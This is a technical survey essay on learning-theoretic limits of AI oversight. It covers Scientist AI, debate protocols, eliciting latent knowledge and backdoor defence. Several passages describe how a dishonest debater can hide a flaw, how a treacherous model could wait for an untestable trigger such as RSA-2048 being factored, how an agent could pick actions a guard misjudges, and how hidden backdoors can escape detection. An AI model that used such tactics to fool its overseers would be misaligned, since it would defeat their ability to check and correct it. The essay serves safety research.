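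Scientist AI, a project of Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, would train a neural network to approximate the posterior. Its hypotheses are statements in natural language. The training data separates established facts from claims, so that "someone wrote X" doesn't count as "X is true". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a predictor would be unlikely to develop goals of its own, because training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world.

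Under their main theorem, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by training loss and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The paper gives arguments that both numbers are small, but no measurements.

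This bound doesn't require an exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues point out that approximation errors alone don't create an incentive for the predictor to steer events. This part of the safety argument can therefore still apply to a trained approximation, if the assumptions about C and R hold.

The accuracy results for the ideal posterior don't carry over to an efficient AI, because they require an amount of computation that may be exponential. Suppose an action is harmful if a pseudorandom function with a secret key turns the action's description into a string that starts with 20 zeros. Then about one action in a million is harmful. After several million observations, an ideal learner that knew the function's code could work out the key and recognise every harmful action, but an efficient predictor can do no better than give each new action a risk of about one in a million.

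For randomly chosen actions, this estimate is right on average. But an agent that knew the key could propose only harmful actions, and a guard that relied on the predictor would let them through. The theorem about dangerous predictors doesn't cover this case, because the predictor's mistakes are honest and the paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power.

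Scientist AI also generates intermediate statements to support its predictions. This could make some problems easier, as chains of thought do for parity, but only if the system can find useful statements.

### When behaviour doesn't determine values

An AI that can predict what people do may still not know what they want. In "Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to infer their values. Behaviour depends on both a goal and a way of choosing, and very different combinations can produce the same actions. For example, a person who always orders tea might prefer tea, or might prefer coffee but order tea out of habit.

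| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | Picks the drink they want most |
| Coffee | Picks the drink they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit of ordering tea |

Observing more orders won't help, because all three explanations predict every order equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation won't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that explanations like these can be almost as short as the shortest possible description of the behaviour, whereas a true account of human goals and biases is probably longer. A value learner therefore needs some assumption about how people choose that it can't get from behaviour alone.

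More computing power would not help with this problem, whereas enough of it would break RSA.

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains a similar ambiguity. One theory predicts when harm occurs, while another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so their relative weights never change. A cautious system can keep both theories and avoid tampering with the records, provided that tampering is harmful under the first theory. This is a sensible way to avoid harm without resolving the ambiguity, but it wouldn't determine which goals a system should pursue.

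Finding someone's values can be intractable even when behaviour determines them. Suppose people accept an offer exactly when it meets their values. Each decision is then a labelled example of a hidden rule. If one-way functions exist and the rule can be any small circuit, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the decisions.

If people instead weigh a known list of features, the rule is a half-space, and linear programming can learn it from consistent decisions. But real decisions are not perfectly consistent. Amit Daniely proved in 2016, under an assumption about random logic puzzles, that if even a small share of decisions can depart arbitrarily from the half-space, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing in the worst case. Efficient algorithms for half-spaces can, however, tolerate purely random mistakes.

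### Questions that people can't answer

Membership queries make some hard classes learnable, so a value learner might ask people about situations it designs. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried learning from such queries in "Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used" (1992). Their algorithm trained a neural network to recognise handwritten characters. It searched between two images with different labels for the point where the label changed, much like the search for relevant bits described earlier.

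Many of the images it generated were mixtures of two characters that people couldn't recognise as either. This happens because ten halvings shrink the gap between the images to about a thousandth of its original size, so most of the questions are about images very close to the boundary, where people's answers are least reliable. The same could easily happen with questions about values, since searching for the exact point at which a person changes their mind would produce strange, finely balanced dilemmas.

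If the learner asks only about realistic situations, it might lose the benefit of asking, as L* does when it can't ask about strings that the source never produces. Angluin's theorem doesn't cover a teacher who answers only sensible questions. People can still provide useful information in other ways, such as by correcting a proposed rule or explaining the steps behind a decision.

### Is human behaviour a hard case?

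The hardness results may not apply to people. The proofs hide keys or noisy parities in the rule to be learned, and nobody has shown that human values contain anything similar. Language models trained by gradient descent predict human writing well, so a lot of human behaviour must have structure that efficient methods can learn. In the forum debate, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*'s author argued that at least half of the wrong models with more prior weight than the truth would fail to predict a single paragraph of text. If so, the first questions would eliminate wrong models much faster than in the worst case.

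However, some human behaviour involves cryptography. A person who decrypts messages at work produces the kind of examples that Kearns and Valiant used. An imitator could do this task by running the same software with the same key, but it couldn't learn to do it by watching.

A more serious problem is that the adversary could be the AI rather than the person. A treacherous model could choose when to stop imitating, and an agent could search for actions whose risk a guard underestimates. One commenter in the debate mentioned a model that waits until someone factors RSA-2048, a well-known 2,048-bit number. Its developers couldn't trigger this behaviour in training, because they would have to factor the number themselves.

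Success at predicting ordinary behaviour is good evidence that an AI can learn to imitate people in ordinary situations. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a model can score very well on average and still be wrong in the few situations an adversary would choose.

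## Does checking a more capable model depend on what can be learned?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with the factors of a large RSA key. Several proposals rely on this gap to let a supervisor oversee a more capable AI system. These proposals still depend on what efficient algorithms can find and learn, because the models that help the supervisor also have limited computing power.

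### Debate

In "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. The judge may be unable to evaluate a whole answer, but the debate narrows to one small disagreement that the judge can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a long program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function, the opponent disputes one step of the trace, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look this up without understanding the program.

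Irving and colleagues proved that, when both sides of a debate play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computer would need exponential time. However, they assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that at least one part is false, but neither debater can work out which.

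For example, suppose we want to know whether 91 is prime. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. This test is fast even for very large numbers, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Alice, a dishonest debater, claims that 91 is prime anyway. She points out that a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 9.5 here, and makes four claims.

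| Alice's claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| 91 has no factor from 2 to 3 | Yes |
| 91 has no factor from 4 to 5 | Yes |
| 91 has no factor from 6 to 7 | No, because 7 × 13 = 91 |
| 91 has no factor from 8 to 9 | Yes |

Her opponent, Bob, has to choose a claim to dispute. With such a small number, he can find the false claim by trying every possible factor. But if N is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, finding the false claim means factoring N. If Alice splits each range into ten smaller ones, it takes about 308 rounds to reach a single number, and Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the argument is wrong somewhere, and Alice doesn't need to know where.

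The judge can't reject every argument of this type, because Bob would also fail to find a flaw if N really were prime. In this example the judge could run the fast test, but other questions may not have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, required that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must need far less time than the debaters. The debate is about the result of following a set of instructions with T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. The simplest protocol has three stages:

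1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

An honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, and the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which a debater or the judge can question a separate copy of a model that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Without cross-examination, Alice can instead describe the state of the work at the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. A dispute over a million steps then takes about 20 rounds, but the judge's time also grows with the memory the task requires.

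Bob never has to search for a hidden flaw, because he can repeat Alice's steps and compare the results. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, so she can't make her argument. Honest debaters face the same restriction. The theorem covers only answers with a written argument that people could check in full given enough time. When Alice proposes her own solution, the theorem doesn't count the time she needs to find it.

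A second theorem allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the task is to review research on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves out a study because she estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes the estimate, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates could add up over many steps, so the theorem uses a number K that measures how sensitive the task is to them. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must change by less than K times that amount. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements. A true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. K can be on the order of T, but the method saves human effort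 only if K grows more slowly than √T. The constants in the published protocol are also so large that the judge would collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question even with K = 1, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

In both theorems, the debaters can look up how a person would answer any question. In practice, they have to predict those answers from training data. The theorems therefore assume the debaters have already learned human judgement, which could itself be hard to learn.

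### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't require a complete written argument. Bob no longer has to find Alice's mistake. He only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
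3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim for a fixed number of rounds, until a human can judge the last one directly.

Alice gains if Bob's later estimates, or the human's final judgement, differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.

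In the factoring example, suppose Alice creates ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Bob says that exactly one range contains it and gives each a probability of 10%, so he can still give Alice's overall claim a probability of 0. If he treated the ranges as independent, his estimates would instead imply a 35% chance that N has no factor in any of them. If Alice says that 10% is too high for some range, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

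The main theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest provers. An honest Alice must be able to answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If each condition holds for at least a share 1 − γ of the questions, then on at least a share 1 − 2γ of them her expected payoff is at least

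1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate. Conversely, for every strategy Alice might use, some estimator keeps her average payoff to at most

P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the share of questions that she answers correctly and η is as small as we like. This second part doesn't require stability. The estimator needs on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² operations for questions of n bits, if we count each use of Alice's strategy as one operation. With ten subclaims, the first two factors alone come to about 10¹⁰, so q has to stay small.

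The stability condition favours arguments with some redundancy. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ is 4. An argument whose ten subclaims must all be true is more fragile. If one subclaim, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion again certainly fails, so ρ is 10.

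An argument with q subclaims never needs a ρ larger than q, but the protocol only helps if ρ is much smaller than q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, compared with q^d if Bob picks subclaims at random. For ten rounds (d = 10), that is about 1,000 debates with ρ = 2 and 10 billion with ρ = 10. The condition therefore rules out arguments in which every step matters, such as long mathematical proofs. If Alice knows only an unstable argument, the protocol may reject it even though it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical steps by computer and using debate for the rest.

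The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find such a strategy another way. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether learning theory could detect that training has stopped at a poor solution. The agenda also points out that the guarantee covers only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, whereas in some uses a single error could be disastrous.

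### Checking a single model

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. It studies how a judge could check a single untrusted model instead. Its main method works for robust tasks, in which the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong.

Suppose a model predicts the 10,000 human judgements that a task needs, and the result is still correct if at most 1% of the predictions are wrong. If more than 100 are wrong, checking 500 at random will find at least one error with a probability of about 99.3%. A larger task with the same 1% tolerance needs about the same number of checks. The judge must also verify that the model asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly, and existing cryptographic methods can do this.

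Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such method can work for every task, essentially because the judge has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them. Robustness is much like stability, since both require that a few errors don't change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues also give a method for cases where the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, a function with a simple algebraic structure. The judge then needs to check only one answer, provided that the model can't break certain cryptography. They see this as a first step towards checking tasks where a simple model could learn the source of answers.

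### Asking a model what it knows

A supervisor could also try to extract information from a model's internal states. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021). In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, the AI's internal states might contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the footage it predicts looks normal.

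The supervisor wants a translator that uses these internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can provide correct answers for training only in situations they understand. A system could fit those answers just as well by predicting what people would believe.

| Situation | Answer from a true translator | Answer from a predictor of human belief |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
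| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage | No | Yes |

A useful translator would have to be right in the last situation, but the training data covers only the other two. The PAC guarantee doesn't help, because it applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. Neither more examples that people understand nor more computing power would distinguish the two systems. It is similarly hard to infer someone's values from behaviour that several different goals could explain.

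Even if people could label every situation correctly, the translator might be hard to learn. Small circuits are hard to learn in general, so an efficient learner could fail if the information were stored in a complicated enough form. But the AI has to use the information to make predictions, so some efficient process can use it. This is some reason for optimism, though it doesn't guarantee that an efficient learner could turn the information into answers that people understand.

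### Defending against hidden triggers

Being able to learn a class of models can also help a supervisor detect tampering. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, another paper from the Alignment Research Center, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a rule from some class.
2. A random input from that source becomes the trigger.
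3. The attacker chooses an altered rule from the same class. It must give the trigger a different label, but differ from the original rule on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original rule with a random input or the altered rule with the trigger, and has to say which.

They proved that if a class is efficiently PAC-learnable, an efficient defender can win with any chosen probability below 1, as long as ε is small enough. The required ε shrinks only polynomially as the input length grows and the allowed chance of failure falls.

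The defender takes a sample of inputs labelled by the suspect rule, learns a new rule from it, and uses the new rule to predict the label of the input being checked. If ε is one in a million and the sample has 10,000 examples, the chance that the sample contains any altered label is at most 1%. The new rule is therefore likely to behave like the original one. The trigger is a random input from the same source, so the new rule will probably predict its original label. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect rule. The argument doesn't cover attackers who can choose the trigger.

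For small circuits in general, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient defence of this kind exists.

A defence can also be easier than learning. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for learning small decision trees from uniformly random examples without queries, but a defender can protect them by counting how many bits the tree examines to label an input. Suppose a tree has 1,000 final labels and the attacker may change its output on fewer than one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. If the original and altered trees examine a and b bits on the trigger, they disagree on every input with the same values for those bits, which is at least one in 2^(a+b) inputs. So a + b must be more than 40, and at least one of the trees must examine more than 20 bits. The original tree examines that many for fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, so the defender can treat any input that requires more than 20 bits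 as suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues left open whether Boolean formulas can be defended efficiently. Kearns and Valiant showed that formulas are hard to learn, so if formulas can be defended efficiently, they would be a natural class that is easier to defend than to learn.

### Weights or answers only

The defender in this game has a complete description of the suspect model, which for a neural network means its weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model on any input, so they can answer their own membership queries. Someone without the weights can still make membership queries if they can choose the model's inputs, but not if they only see its outputs in ordinary use.

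The weights also show how the model reaches an answer. The defence for decision trees needs this, because a label alone doesn't show how many bits the tree examined. Intermediate steps can also make learning much easier, as with chains of thought. But neither kind of access lets the supervisor determine whether an answer is true. In the vault example, researchers with the weights could change the AI's internal states and see how its predictions change, but they would still lack correct labels for the cases that deceive people.

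Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden triggers are infeasible to detect by examining a model in advance, even with full access to the model, including its weights. This is why Christiano and colleagues' defender examines a particular input while the model is in use. In 2024, Goldwasser and another group of colleagues gave efficient defences for some simple classes, namely functions that are close to linear or close to polynomial. Their defender needs only the suspect model's answers, which it uses to compute a replacement label that is accurate on average.

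### The cost of reaching agreement

People also have to tell an AI system what they want. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication this takes. The model has N agents, including people and AI systems, and M objectives, each of which scores every possible situation from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update by Bayes' rule. They agree if, for every objective, their expected scores are within ε of each other with high probability.

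The published version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states that in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. This bound applies even to agents with unlimited computing power. In the 2025 proof, each agent has a private number for each objective, and the score depends on the sum of these numbers. Describing a number to within one part in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the objectives have nothing in common, so each one needs its own messages.

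The N² factor is doubtful because the 2025 proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the proof's own example, every agent could send its number to a coordinator, who would send back the total. Total communication would then grow only like N log(N/ε) for each objective.

With one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and ε = 1/1,000, the formula gives about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, ignoring constant factors. Communication becomes impractical only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every situation needs its own. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable depends on the number being that large. In the discussion of Nayebi's summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, one commenter argued that needing many bits matters less if most of the alignment happens while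 a model trains on existing text. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter agreed but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text amount to about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. Bits from existing text are certainly easier to get than bits from asking people new questions.

Another of Nayebi's bounds also grows with the number of possible situations, D, and with how different the agents' initial beliefs are. It applies only to methods in which the agents first construct a shared prior and each bit has a limited effect on their beliefs. Since 30 yes-or-no features allow about a billion situations, the bound could be very large.

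These bounds count only communication. Nayebi finds that when agents have limited computing power and learn about each other by sampling, their computation can grow exponentially with D in the worst case.

A problem can require little communication but an infeasible amount of computation. For example, sending someone the key of a pseudorandom function may take only 128 bits, but no efficient learner can predict the function's outputs without the key. People can't write down their values as they could a key, so an AI system has to work them out from examples and answers. This may take a lot of computation even when little communication would be enough.
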